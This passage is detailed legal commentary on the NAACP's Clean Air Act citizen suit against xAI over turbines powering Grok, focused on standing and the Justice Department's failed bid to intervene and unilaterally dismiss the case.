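xAI's second argument concerns standing, the right to bring a particular lawsuit. The Constitution requires a plaintiff to have an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. An organization can meet this requirement through its members. At least one of them must have standing individually, the case must relate to the organization's purpose, and neither the claims nor the remedy can require members to take part in person.

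xAI's objection comes from the statute. It told the court in July that the NAACP wanted to sue "on behalf of others", whether its members or the government, and that the Clean Air Act does not allow this, according to MLex. The argument presumably rests on the words in § 7604 that let any person sue "on his own behalf". On this reading, a woman who lives beside the turbines could sue over the air she breathes, but an association to which she belongs could not do it for her. Her injury could be perfectly real and the association would still have no right to sue under the Act.

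This reading has some basis in the text. "On his own behalf" must mean something, and an organization whose case depends on its members' injuries could be described as suing for them. But the phrase may only mean that citizen plaintiffs sue as themselves and not as representatives of the government or the public. An organization that sues in its own name to advance its own mission would meet that requirement. The Act also defines "person" to include associations, which often have no health interests to protect except those of their members. If associations could sue only over their own injuries, such as damage to their property, the definition would be much less useful to them.

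In its opposition to xAI's motion, the NAACP argued that the text of the Act and older common-law traditions support private enforcement, and that no court has ruled otherwise, MLex reports. Its May brief cites two decisions from 2000 in which organizations relied on their members' injuries. *Texans United* was a Clean Air Act case in the Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind Brown. The Supreme Court decided *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* under the Clean Water Act, whose citizen-suit section also contains the words "on his own behalf". Both precedents count against xAI, but they are best known for their holdings on constitutional standing, and xAI could respond that nobody in those cases had pressed the point about the statute's wording.

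Brown held that the NAACP does have statutory standing, Ireland reports. Part of her constitutional ruling suggests how she understands the phrase. Stan quotes her explaining that people who bring citizen suits do not exercise executive power because they sue "on their own behalf, in their own name". If the NAACP sues on its own behalf in that sense, it also meets the statute's condition.

A win for xAI on this point might have ended the dispute only briefly. Individual NAACP members could have filed their own suit, although they would probably have had to give new notice and wait 60 days before bringing some of the claims. The longer-term effect would have been larger, because people living near a plant would have had to sue in their own names.

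### The evidence of injury

The NAACP must still show that its members have standing under the Constitution. Its May brief relies on statements from six people who live, work or attend church near the plant. Stephanie Norvell lives less than a mile away. She and her husband have survived cancer and have heart conditions, and she worries about the pollution when she gardens or has guests on her deck. Tracy Thornton, who also lives within a mile, likes to relax in his garage with the door open after long shifts.

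The Fifth Circuit has been fairly generous about what counts as an injury in pollution lawsuits. In *Texans United* it treated breathing and smelling polluted air as an injury, and in 2026 it accepted residents' allegations that polluted air would harm their health. The NAACP's members do not have to prove that the turbines have already made them ill.

The NAACP also uses computer modeling that MZX Tech submitted to get the permit for the permanent plant. The model predicted that pollution would exceed "significant impact levels", thresholds that regulators use to assess permits, as far as 20 kilometers away, an area that includes the members' homes and churches. The model describes a different set of turbines, and exceeding one of these thresholds does not mean that the air is unsafe. But the modeling is useful evidence that pollution from the site reaches the members, especially as the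 temporary turbines could emit several times as much nitrogen oxides as the permanent ones.

xAI may contest this evidence later. Greenberg Traurig observes that recent Fifth Circuit decisions on environmental citizen suits have examined standing and remedies closely. The NAACP may have to connect its members' injuries to particular violations, which could be harder for formaldehyde than for nitrogen oxides.

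### What the denial settles

A motion to dismiss tests whether a lawsuit would have a legal basis if the facts in the complaint were true. The judge does not hear witnesses or decide whose experts are right. By denying xAI's motion, Brown settled some questions of law for this stage of the case: trailers do not turn the Southaven plant into a mobile source, MDEQ's letter does not bind the court, and the Act lets the NAACP sue. She can revise these rulings before final judgment, the Fifth Circuit can reverse them on appeal, and they do not bind judges in other cases.

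xAI will probably find it hard to overcome the mobile-source ruling with new evidence, because there is little doubt about the important facts. Nobody seems to claim that the turbines propel themselves or generate power while moving. The NAACP also argues, citing Supreme Court decisions, that a company claiming an exemption must prove it applies. xAI could try to show that another exemption applies, but it has concentrated on this one.

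The NAACP still has much to prove, including xAI's own role, since MZX Tech told MDEQ that it was responsible for installing and running the turbines. As evidence of that role, the NAACP cites the xAI executives' dealings with MDEQ and the original application for the permanent plant, which listed an xAI employee as the responsible official. The NAACP must also show that the plant's potential emissions exceed the thresholds for major sources. The first claim does not depend on those thresholds, so it now looks like the easiest of the three to win.

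The order also did not shut down the turbines. To get a preliminary injunction, the NAACP has to show that it is likely to win, that its members would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favors them, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Brown's reading of the permit rules helps the NAACP show that it is likely to win. On the balance of hardship, xAI said in its June motion that a sudden loss of power would largely stop Grok from functioning, according to MLex.

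## How the government joined the case as a plaintiff

On 15 June, the day xAI asked Brown to dismiss the suit, the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff alongside the NAACP and also sought its dismissal. Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, wrote that the department had moved "to join the lawsuit with SpaceXAI", which describes the department's aim but not the role it formally requested.

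The reason is that a plaintiff can end a federal lawsuit in a way a defendant cannot. A defendant who wants a case dismissed must give the judge a legal ground, such as lack of standing, and the judge may reject it, as Brown later rejected xAI's. Under Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(i) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff can drop the case without a court order by filing a notice before the defendant serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment. An answer responds to the complaint point by point, and a motion for summary judgment asks the judge to decide the case without a trial.

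The U.S. Department of Justice called this an "absolute right", quoting a 2005 Fifth Circuit decision. It also told Brown that a district court "has no adjudicatory role" where the rule applies, a phrase from a 2023 Supreme Court case about whistleblower suits. If that was correct, the government, unlike a defendant, could end the case without Brown deciding whether the turbines needed permits or whether the government had good reasons for protecting them.

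xAI's choice of filing kept this route open, because a motion to dismiss is not an answer. But the opportunity was temporary. After Brown denied xAI's motion on 30 October, the rules gave the company 14 days to answer unless she set another date. Once a defendant has answered, a plaintiff who wants to drop the case needs either the agreement of every party that has appeared or an order from the judge, who can attach conditions.

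A plaintiff who drops a case normally gives up only its own claims, and any other plaintiff can continue. The government had no claims of its own against xAI and wanted to end the NAACP's. So besides becoming a plaintiff, it needed a right to dismiss another party's claims. It said the Clean Air Act, read in light of Article II, gave it that right.

The government used intervention in a new way. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the government moved to end the case without filing its own enforcement action. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* finds no earlier case in which the government joined a citizen suit against a private party to argue that the court must dismiss it. The limit to private parties matters because citizens also sue EPA under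 § 7604, and the government, as the defendant in those cases, routinely asks for dismissal.

### From the May notice to the June motion

The government first appeared in the case within a week of the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, when it notified Brown before the 13 May status conference that it was "evaluating possible intervention or amicus participation". An amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", offers the judge arguments without becoming a party, and cannot drop claims, call witnesses or appeal. The notice did not commit the government to either course or to a side, but Tabuchi (2026), reporting for The New York Times the day after the conference, correctly understood it as preparation to help defend xAI.

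Brown then set a 15 June deadline for xAI to respond to the injunction request and file any motion to dismiss, and for the government to file any motion to intervene or other substantive motion. Both filed on the last day, so the shared timing is no evidence that they coordinated, although they may have.

The government devoted only a short paragraph of its memorandum to whether it could join the case. Under Rule 24(a)(1), a court must admit anyone to whom a federal statute gives an "unconditional right to intervene", and the government said § 7604(c)(2) gives it that right. An outsider without such a statute usually faces a harder test under Rule 24(a)(2) and must show that the case could damage an interest of its own that the existing parties do not adequately protect.

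As a fallback, the government could have invoked Rule 24(b), which allows a judge to admit a federal agency when a case involves a statute the agency administers, as EPA does the Clean Air Act. But that would have left the decision to Brown's discretion, and a party admitted that way would have had a harder time claiming that it could end the case without her. The June motion relied entirely on the right in § 7604(c)(2), so that provision's exact wording mattered.

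### The Administrator or the United States

The Clean Air Act gives the EPA Administrator the right to intervene, but the June motion came from "The United States of America". The NAACP responded that the right belongs to the Administrator, not to the Justice Department or the administration as a whole, E&E News reported. It also asked Brown to strike the motion, which would have removed it from consideration.

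The NAACP's reading has good support in the text. The next sentence of subsection (c)(2), on whom a judgment binds, refers to "the United States" rather than "the Administrator." Congress used both terms within a few words of each other, so it probably did not consider them interchangeable. The June memorandum substituted "the United States" for "the Administrator" both when it paraphrased the subsection and when it cited the Supreme Court's *Laidlaw* decision. In the cited passage, the Court wrote that an executive branch opposed to a citizen suit could act through the Administrator of EPA.

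Justice Department lawyers could represent the EPA Administrator, since another section of the Act, 42 U.S.C. § 7605, has him ask the Attorney General to represent him in civil cases. But these lawyers had not said they were representing him. Their memorandum stated that the United States, "through the Department of Justice", had determined that dismissal was in the public interest. It cited one of Zeldin's policy initiatives on AI, but no decision by him about this lawsuit. ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* reported that when journalists asked EPA about the case that week, the agency referred them to the Justice Department and said it was not a party in the dispute. This was true, since Brown had not yet admitted anyone to the case, but it hardly suggested that the Administrator was exercising a right to join.

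The government can reply that the distinction has little substance. The Administrator acts for the United States when he litigates in his official capacity, and he answers to the same President as the Attorney General. The sentence about judgments also seems to rest on the assumption that the United States can become a party to a citizen suit, and intervention by the Administrator is the obvious way for that to happen.

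Still, Congress may have had a reason to choose the Administrator, who runs the air-pollution program and has to work with the courts' interpretations of its rules. The government's June filing relied heavily on military and economic policy, which are other officials' responsibilities. If the right to intervene belongs to the Administrator, he at least has to make the request in his own name. In this case, that also ties the request to his agency, which had written five months earlier that a turbine on a trailer can be stationary.

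The government answered the objection on 7 July with two filings. In one, it opposed the NAACP's motion to strike, arguing that the request "falls woefully short of the high bar for striking filings", according to MLex's *US defends right to intervene in NAACP's xAI air pollution lawsuit* (2026), and accused the NAACP of using the Act to pursue "its own environmental-enforcement goals". The procedural point was fair, because the main federal rule on striking material, Rule 12(f), applies to pleadings such as complaints and answers, and a motion to intervene is not a pleading. A party that thinks a motion has no legal basis can instead ask the judge to deny it.

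The other filing was an amended motion to intervene and dismiss. MLex's *US adds EPA to amended bid to intervene in NAACP lawsuit* (2026) describes it as clarifying that the Justice Department was acting on behalf of Zeldin, who has the statutory right to intervene. E&E News called it a correction of "an apparent mistake". If it was a clarification, the department had been acting for Zeldin since June, which is hard to reconcile with what EPA told reporters. Either way, the government no longer relied on the claim that the Act gives that right to the United States itself.

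The change came 22 days after Brown's deadline for intervention motions, but the delay was unlikely to matter much. Rule 24(a) requires a "timely" motion, but the Act lets the Administrator intervene "at any time in the proceeding", and in July the case had barely begun. If Brown had struck the original motion, Zeldin could presumably have filed a new one. Although the NAACP's objection was correct about the text, it was unlikely to keep the government out for long.

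### What the October 19 order allowed

Brown did not rule on intervention for another three months. By then the government had already appealed, treating the delay as a denial of its request. In her October 19 order, she held that the EPA Administrator may intervene, according to The Dispute Index. This follows the wording of the Act. Brown thus agreed with the NAACP about who holds the right to intervene, but she still let the government join the case because its amended motion had named the correct officer.

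The change of name made little difference to who runs the government's side. Brown herself referred to "the United States" when discussing what the government could do after joining. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the October pleading is titled "United States' Complaint for Declaratory Relief", though a footnote in it refers to the court's direction to EPA. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and lead counsel Andrew Darlington signed for the government in both June and October.

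The larger disagreement was over what rights a party gains by intervening. The government cited two Fifth Circuit decisions. Under *Marcaida v. Rascoe* (1978), someone who intervenes as of right has the status of an original party. Under *Donovan v. Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers* (1983), as the government reads it, that status brings the procedural rights needed to litigate the matter fully. An intervenor can generally file motions, demand evidence from the other parties, question witnesses and appeal a final judgment. The government argued that in a Clean Air Act citizen suit, an intervenor's rights must also include the right to end the case.

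Brown accepted the first step but not the last. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) quotes her as writing that what the government can do after intervention "is another matter". Separating the two issues is consistent with the cases the government cited. They give an intervenor the status of an original party, which the NAACP already has, and the NAACP could not dismiss claims that the government had brought. To have more power than the NAACP, the government needed something beyond the ordinary rules on intervention.

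Joining the case is useful to the government even without the power to dismiss it. As a party, the government can oppose the preliminary injunction, offer evidence about the military's use of Grok, and appeal a judgment against xAI if it can show that the judgment injures the government. But joining also exposes the government to written questions and demands for documents from other parties, so the NAACP could now ask it to support its claims about how much Grok depends on these turbines. The government would probably refuse some requests to protect secrets, and Brown would have to rule on the refusals.

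An intervenor may also need constitutional standing. In *Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a party intervening as of right needs its own standing to seek relief that no existing party with standing is seeking. The NAACP wants the turbines shut down and penalties paid, and the government wants neither. The government could answer that a private suit against its wishes injures its interest in controlling the enforcement of federal law. That would probably be enough for standing, but it again raises the question of whether the government is entitled to such control.

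### The missing pleading

Brown allowed the government to take part only if it filed a pleading by 23 October, four days after her order. Under Rule 24(c), a motion to intervene must come with a pleading "that sets out the claim or defense for which intervention is sought". In June the government had filed a motion, a memorandum, a declaration from a Defense Department official and Governor Reeves's letter, but no pleading.

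Judges sometimes excuse this omission when the motion makes the intervenor's position clear, and it was clear what the government wanted. But the requirement exists so that the other parties know which claims they have to answer and the judge knows what there is to decide. A memorandum of legal argument does not serve that purpose, because nobody has to admit or deny its contents.

The requirement was also awkward for the government because a plaintiff's pleading is a complaint, which has to make a claim against someone. The obvious claim in a Clean Air Act case was that xAI had violated the Act, which the government did not want to argue. Without any claim, it was hard to see how the government was a plaintiff. The government met the deadline with its complaint against the NAACP, which it called a crossclaim, the term for a claim against a party on one's own side of a case.

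## The claimed right to dismiss under the Clean Air Act

Section 7604 contains no clause that lets the government drop the NAACP's claims, so in its June memorandum the U.S. Department of Justice derived such a right in four steps:

1. Someone who intervenes as of right has the status of an original party, so the government would be a plaintiff like the NAACP.
2. Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(i) lets a plaintiff dismiss an action before the defendant answers, and xAI had not answered.
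3. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal and state governments are the primary enforcers, and private citizens only supplement them.
4. Citizens therefore may not seek relief that the government has chosen to forgo, and the right to intervene must include a right to dismiss a suit that seeks it.

Brown agreed that the government may join the case and that EPA is a primary enforcer of the Act, but not that either fact lets the government end someone else's lawsuit. The government also argued that its reading avoids doubts about whether the Constitution allows suits like this one, but that argument helps only if the Act's text can support that reading.

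### Dropping another plaintiff's claims

The government relied on the part of Rule 41 under which "the plaintiff may dismiss an action". The literal wording gives the government some support, because an "action" usually means the whole lawsuit rather than one party's share of it, and the government would be a plaintiff. The Justice Department wrote that it made no difference whether the NAACP objected.

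But the same reading would let any plaintiff end any other plaintiff's case. Suppose two neighbors sue a factory over smoke, and the factory pays one of them to settle. If that neighbor could dismiss the entire action before the factory answered the complaint, the factory would escape both claims by paying only one plaintiff. Courts avoid this by treating a plaintiff's dismissal as giving up only that plaintiff's own claims.

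When EPA sues a polluter in federal court over an emission standard, § 7604 of the Clean Air Act lets any person join the case as of right. If joining as of right brought the power to dismiss the whole action, the NAACP could join an EPA lawsuit against a power company and end it before the company answered the complaint. The government presumably does not accept that result, so the power it claims cannot come from an intervenor's status and Rule 41 alone.

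The Rule 41 precedents the Justice Department cited do not settle whether it could dismiss the NAACP's claims. The "absolute right" to dismiss concerns whether a judge can stop a plaintiff from dropping a case, and leaves open whose claims the plaintiff can drop. The Supreme Court's remark that a district court "has no adjudicatory role" applies where "Rule 41 entitles the movant to a dismissal", a condition the Justice Department also quoted. The parties disagreed about whether the rule entitled the government to dismiss the NAACP's claims, so someone had to decide that question.

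Under Rule 41, a plaintiff that dismisses its case by notice can sue again unless the notice states otherwise. The government therefore also asked for dismissal with prejudice, which would have permanently ended the NAACP's claims without any ruling on whether they were valid. A plaintiff can choose to give up its own claims this way, but here the government would have made that choice for the NAACP.

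In practice, Rule 41 supplies only the procedure, and the government's case depends on the Clean Air Act. If the claimed power to dismiss came from the rule alone, it would expire when xAI answered the complaint. But the Act lets the Administrator intervene "at any time in the proceeding", so the government could argue that a power based on the Act lasts until judgment, although Rule 41 normally requires a court order after an answer.

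### Gwaltney and the relief the government forgoes

The government is right that citizens have a secondary role in enforcement. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court wrote that citizen suits are meant to "supplement rather than to supplant" government enforcement. The harder issue is whether the government's priority in enforcement also gives it control over citizen suits.

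*Gwaltney* was about a meatpacking plant in Virginia that repeatedly exceeded the limits in its water-pollution permit between 1981 and 1984. Two environmental groups sued in June 1984, a few weeks after the last recorded violation. The Court held that the Clean Water Act did not allow citizens to sue over violations that were entirely in the past. Plaintiffs had to allege in good faith that the violations were continuing, at least intermittently.

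The Justice Department relied heavily on an example the Court gave as one of its reasons. In the example, EPA orders a company to comply and agrees not to seek penalties. The Court wrote that if citizens could later sue for the penalties that EPA "chose to forgo", EPA would lose much of its discretion to enforce the law in the public interest. The Justice Department drew from this a general rule that citizens cannot seek relief the government has decided against.

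But the Court's example was narrower. In it, EPA gives up the penalties on condition that the company takes some extreme corrective action, such as installing expensive machinery that the law does not otherwise require. The Justice Department omitted this condition. Under the bargain the Court described, the public gets cleaner water sooner and the company gets relief from penalties. A later citizen suit would undo that bargain and make companies less willing to agree to future ones.

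EPA has made no such bargain with xAI. The nearest thing is the agreed order that the state of Mississippi signed with MZX Tech in July, more than three months after the NAACP sued. It requires the company to keep its existing pollution controls rather than install better ones. The example also concerned only penalties, whereas the NAACP wants an order to stop the plant until it has permits. The Justice Department answered that a right to dismiss the action covers every kind of relief in it, which is true if the right exists.

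The same opinion also contains language that helps the NAACP. The Court described citizen suits as a way to reduce pollution when the government "cannot or will not command compliance". The words "will not" seem to include a government that has reviewed a violation and decided not to act. Neither passage settles whether the government can end a citizen suit, since no government official in *Gwaltney* had asked the Court to stop the case. Still, it is difficult to read an opinion that describes citizen suits this way as support for a federal veto over them.

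Congress also amended § 7604 in 1990, after *Gwaltney*, to allow suits against anyone alleged "to have violated" the Act, if there is evidence that the violation was repeated. This gave citizens under the Clean Air Act much of what *Gwaltney* had denied them under the Clean Water Act. The same amendments first allowed citizens to seek civil penalties. Congress kept governments as the primary enforcers, so *Gwaltney* is still relevant. But the Court's worry about citizens seeking penalties for past violations carries less weight under a statute that expressly lets them do so.

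### City of Dallas and the meaning of failure

The government's best binding precedent is *Environmental Conservation Organization v. City of Dallas* (2008), in which the Fifth Circuit ended a citizen suit because of a federal settlement. An environmental group had sued Dallas under the Clean Water Act over pollution from the city's storm drains. While that case was pending, the federal government brought its own case and settled it through a consent decree, which a judge approves and can enforce. The Fifth Circuit held that the group's suit was now moot, meaning the court had nothing left to remedy, because the group had not shown a realistic prospect that the violations would continue despite the decree.

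The Justice Department quoted the court's concern that letting the group seek more "would effectively cede primary enforcement authority" to citizens. The statement is strong and comes from the court that hears appeals from Brown. But the citizen suit ended because Dallas was complying, or at least was under a court order to comply. No federal decree binds xAI, and the NAACP alleges that the turbines still have no permits. *City of Dallas* supports the government only if a decision not to enforce has the same effect as enforcement.

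The lower-court cases that the government cited have the same limitation:

- In *Ellis v. Gallatin Steel* (2004), the Sixth Circuit refused to let citizens seek stricter relief than EPA had already obtained.
- In *EPA v. City of Green Forest* (1990), the Eighth Circuit held that a consent decree blocked citizens' claims even though EPA had sued after they did.
- In *Karr v. Hefner* (2007), the Tenth Circuit held that a government prosecution need not be "far-reaching or zealous" to count as diligent.

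In all three cases, the government had already acted against the polluter. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program says such cases limit citizen enforcement "at the margins", which seems fair.

The government also cites *Dubois v. Thomas* (1987), the source of its warning that citizens may not "commandeer the federal enforcement machinery". In that case, a citizen wanted a court to make EPA take enforcement action, and the Eighth Circuit refused. The NAACP, which has its own lawyers and experts, wants Brown to order xAI to comply and is not asking EPA to do anything.

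The Justice Department anticipated the objection that EPA had done nothing, and its answer is probably the most ingenious part of the memorandum. In *City of Dallas*, the Fifth Circuit repeated a statement from *Gwaltney* that citizen suits are proper only if government agencies "fail to exercise their enforcement responsibility". The government said it had exercised that responsibility by considering the NAACP's suit, finding it contrary to the public interest and intervening to tell the court so. It added that Mississippi had reviewed xAI's plans and reached the same view. On this account, citizens may sue only polluters that the authorities have overlooked, because a deliberate decision not to pursue a polluter counts as exercising enforcement responsibility.

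"Fail" can carry that meaning, since a person who decides not to attend a party has not exactly failed to attend. But the word can also mean only that something did not happen, and the government's meaning would be hard to apply. In almost any citizen suit, the government's inaction could count as a deliberate decision once the defendant asked it to look at the case. The Justice Department also maintained that Brown could not review its reasons, so she would be unable to tell a careful judgment from a favor.

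The clearest judicial support for the government's position comes from a dissent in a 2024 Fifth Circuit case against ExxonMobil. Judge Edith Jones, joined in the dissent by seven other judges, wrote in a footnote that the Act authorizes citizen suits "only with the consent of governing authorities". The dissent does not bind Brown, but it could interest the judges who hear an appeal.

### Heckler and the choice not to enforce

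*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) is the leading case on an agency's discretion not to enforce the law. Death-row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to intervene because the states planned to execute them with drugs it had never approved for that use. When the FDA declined, they sued. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review a decision not to enforce, because an agency has to weigh its resources, its chances of success and its other priorities. This presumption against review does not hold if Congress has set guidelines for the agency to follow.

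The Justice Department relied on *Heckler* to argue that Brown could not review its reasons for protecting xAI, and that the Act must leave room for a considered choice not to enforce it. *Heckler* would be a serious obstacle if the NAACP had sued EPA to make it prosecute xAI, but the NAACP sued xAI itself. Brown can decide whether the turbines need permits without judging whether EPA was wise to stay out, and whatever she decides, EPA remains free not to prosecute.

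The Clean Air Act also differs from the drug laws in *Heckler* because section 7604 lets citizens sue polluters. Congress had reserved enforcement of the drug laws to the government, so the prisoners could not sue to enforce them. *Heckler* therefore explains why citizens usually cannot force an agency to sue, but it does not address whether they may sue in the agency's place.

The government's practical complaint is stronger. If the NAACP wins, xAI may have to pay penalties and shut down turbines that the government wants to keep running, even if EPA never has to prosecute. The Justice Department warned that citizens would be using federal enforcement powers without regard to federal interests. However, this happens to some degree whenever citizens win a case that the government would not have brought. Congress allowed those cases anyway and left judges some discretion over penalties and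 injunctions.

Greenberg Traurig's more basic objection is that the government has blurred two kinds of decision. Enforcement discretion normally concerns how firmly to respond when someone breaches a legal duty. In Southaven, neither EPA nor Mississippi required xAI to seek a PSD permit at all. That is a view about what the law requires, and courts regularly decide such questions. If the view is right, xAI can win on the merits without a government veto. If it is wrong, treating it as discretion would let regulators waive a permit requirement that Congress wrote into the Act.

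### The power Congress did provide

The diligent-prosecution bar is the main textual obstacle to the government's theory. Under that provision, Congress let government action block a citizen suit only when the government has filed its own lawsuit "to require compliance" and is pursuing it diligently. When Congress sets conditions on a power, courts are reluctant to infer a second power that does the same thing without those conditions. If EPA could end a citizen suit by objecting to it, it would rarely need to bring its own case to block one.

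The government instead read the bar on citizen suits as a sign of federal priority that "reinforces, rather than divests" its discretion. This argument has some force. A prosecution need not be zealous, so EPA might block a citizen suit with a case that asks for very little. Such a case could differ little in practice from no case at all, which raises the question of why the law should treat the two so differently.

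One answer is that even a weak government case is public. The government has to allege a violation, the affected citizens can join, and a judge has to approve any consent decree. A judge can also find that the prosecution was not diligent. In the dispute that led to the Supreme Court's *Laidlaw* decision of 2000, South Carolina sued a polluter in state court. The polluter's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, and the polluter paid the filing fee. The two sides settled on the last day before the citizens were free to sue. A federal judge found that this was not diligent prosecution and let the citizen suit go ahead. On the government's theory, EPA could block a citizen suit without filing any case, even though a case like South Carolina's would not block one.

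The claimed power would also be broader than the bar, which prevents a citizen from starting a suit when a government case already exists and covers only claims under subsection (a)(1). The government wanted to dismiss a suit that was already two months old, including all three of its claims, one of which concerned the missing PSD permit. With that power, the government could have blocked more of the NAACP's case without prosecuting xAI than it could have by prosecuting the company vigorously.

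The Harvard program found it "largely unexplained" how the government got from the bar to a general power to stop citizen enforcement. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, accused the Justice Department of misapplying the provision. Much of the explanation in the department's memorandum is a constitutional argument. It argued that forcing the executive to prosecute xAI to end the NAACP's suit would take away the executive's choice not to prosecute anyone. As a reading of the statute, this mostly restates the department's conclusion that it can stop citizen suits.

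EPA could have used its own enforcement powers to sue xAI during the 60 days after it received the NAACP's notice in February. It could still sue, negotiate a consent decree and argue under *City of Dallas* that the NAACP's claims are moot. Claims for penalties for past violations might survive, however, because of the 1990 amendments. The government has presumably not tried this because it would have to seek compliance from a company that it says should face no enforcement.

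### Telling the court and controlling the case

The Justice Department also pointed to other provisions that give federal officials a role in citizen suits. Officials receive notice before many suits and a copy of every complaint, and they can intervene and review proposed settlements. The department argued that these roles show the central importance of federal officials, and that Congress designed the provisions partly to let the government oppose suits that conflict with its policies.

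That is probably right about their purpose, but the passages the department quoted describe the government opposing a suit, not ending it. In both, the government presents its views to a court, which it would not need to do if it could dismiss the case at will. In *Laidlaw*, the Supreme Court wrote that an executive branch opposed to a citizen suit could intervene to "bring the Government's views to the attention of the court". A statement in Congress in 1985 described the government's ability to "point out to a court" where a ruling would conflict with its own enforcement program.

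Two other rules support the same conclusion. The government has 45 days to comment on a proposed settlement or intervene, and a judgment does not bind the United States unless it is a party. These rules fit more naturally with a system in which citizen suits go ahead whether or not the government approves, and the government protects itself by commenting, joining or staying out. They would still have some use if the government could dismiss citizen suits, because it might choose not to.

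The government's strongest legislative history is a Senate report from 1970, when Congress created the citizen suit. The report describes cases in which an agency "had not initiated abatement proceedings" but a court might still dismiss a citizen's suit. This is evidence that Congress did not expect every suit to proceed just because the government had not sued. However, the report describes courts considering the suit "against the background of the agency action". That requires both an agency action and a judge to consider it, whereas the Justice Department was asking for a dismissal that involved no judgment by the court.

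### The comparison with the False Claims Act

Congress has given the government the power to dismiss private suits under another law, the False Claims Act. That law lets private people, known as relators, bring *qui tam* actions against those who defraud the government. Under 31 U.S.C. § 3730(c)(2)(A), the government may dismiss the suit "notwithstanding the objections of the person initiating the action" if the relator has notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Congress added this clause in 1986, four years before it rewrote the intervention provision of the Clean Air Act.

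The Supreme Court interpreted the clause in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). Jesse Polansky, a doctor, alleged that a company had helped hospitals overcharge the federal Medicare program. The government at first declined to take over the suit. After years of litigation, it concluded that the suit's burdens outweighed its potential benefits and asked the court to dismiss it. The Court held that the government can seek dismissal if it intervenes, even late in the case, and that Rule 41 then governs the dismissal. Because the company had already answered the complaint, the government needed a court order, but the Court said judges should grant such requests in all but exceptional cases.

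The government's request in the xAI case resembles the one in *Polansky*, although it came two months into the case rather than after years of litigation. In both cases the government wanted to intervene and dismiss a private suit over the plaintiff's objection. According to Greenberg Traurig, the NAACP replied in July that *Polansky* involved a *qui tam* action under a statute with materially different text. The differences are considerable:

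| | False Claims Act | Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| In whose name the suit proceeds | The government's | The citizen's |
| How the suit starts | The relator files under seal, and the government has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over | The citizen gives 60 days' notice of most claims, then sues publicly |
| Who gets the money | The government, with a share for the relator, usually 15 to 30 percent | The Treasury, except for up to $100,000 for public projects |
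| Government intervention after the start | With the court's permission, for good cause | At any time, as of right |
| Who runs the case after the government joins | The government has "primary responsibility" | No provision |
| Government's power to dismiss over objection | Express, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing | No provision |

In *Polansky*, the court applied Rule 41 to decide how to handle a dismissal that the False Claims Act had already authorized. The Clean Air Act has no clause authorizing the government to dismiss, so the Justice Department had to rely on Rule 41 for more than procedure in the xAI case. Beveridge & Diamond wrote that a government win would create "an implied authority analogous to" the express authority in the False Claims Act.

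The implied power would be stronger than the express one in one respect. Under the express power, a relator has a right to a hearing before the government dismisses the case. The Justice Department offered to present oral argument if Brown would find it useful, but under its theory the NAACP had no right to a hearing and Brown had nothing to decide. Congress would have had to grant this broader power without mentioning it.

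The Court in *Polansky* also deferred to the government partly because a *qui tam* suit alleges an injury "to the Government alone". The relator is pursuing the government's claim for money it lost. The NAACP says that the turbines injure its members, who breathe the air near the plant. The government can reply that any penalties would go to the Treasury, so that part of the case resembles a claim on its behalf. The comparison is reasonable for penalties but much weaker for an order requiring pollution controls, which would benefit the neighbors directly.

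The contrast with the False Claims Act does not by itself prove that the Clean Air Act contains no power to dismiss. Congress passed the two laws at different times for different purposes, and it does not always use the same words for the same idea. But the Justice Department itself noted the difference in a footnote defending its constitutional argument. It observed that the False Claims Act "expressly retains" federal control over private suits, including the power to dismiss them, in order to show that *qui tam* suits intrude less on the executive. The observation also shows how Congress wrote a power to dismiss when it wanted the government to have one.

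### The October 19 order

Brown found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that would let the United States dismiss a citizen suit unilaterally, Earthjustice reports. The phrase "fairly possible" comes from the rule that courts should prefer a reading of a statute that avoids serious constitutional doubts. That rule applies only if the text allows more than one plausible reading, and Brown ruled that the government's reading was not plausible. She added that she did not share the government's constitutional doubts, so the rule would not have helped it anyway.

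The judge agreed that EPA is "a primary enforcer" of the Act but rejected the conclusion the government drew from this. EPA's role "does not mean that the federal government retains complete control" over all litigation under the Act, she wrote, as *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* reports. The government's precedents do not settle this point. In *City of Dallas* and similar cases, government enforcement took priority over citizen enforcement, but none of them gave the government control over a citizen's case when the government was taking no enforcement action itself.

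Brown also answered the argument that a deliberate decision not to enforce the Act is not a failure to enforce it. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Act. The phrase "for whatever reason" covers neglect, lack of money and deliberate policy. Brown therefore did not have to judge the government's motives for protecting xAI, since even good reasons would not have given it the power to dismiss the suit.

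This seems the better reading of the Act. The government's theory combines three true premises: intervenors have the rights of parties, plaintiffs can drop their cases, and governments come first in enforcing the Act. But a party's rights do not include dropping someone else's claims, and Congress spelled out in § 7604 what a government must do to put its own enforcement ahead of a citizen's. The Act has no provision that turns this priority into the power to veto a citizen's suit, which the government's theory requires.

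Brown rejected only a right to end the suit "unilaterally", meaning without a decision by the court. The Dispute Index likewise summarizes the holding as a denial of "unilateral dismissal power". The government can still argue that a particular claim fails for a legal reason, or that some of the relief the NAACP wants would harm the public, but it has to persuade Brown, as xAI does.

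## The argument that the Constitution requires dismissal

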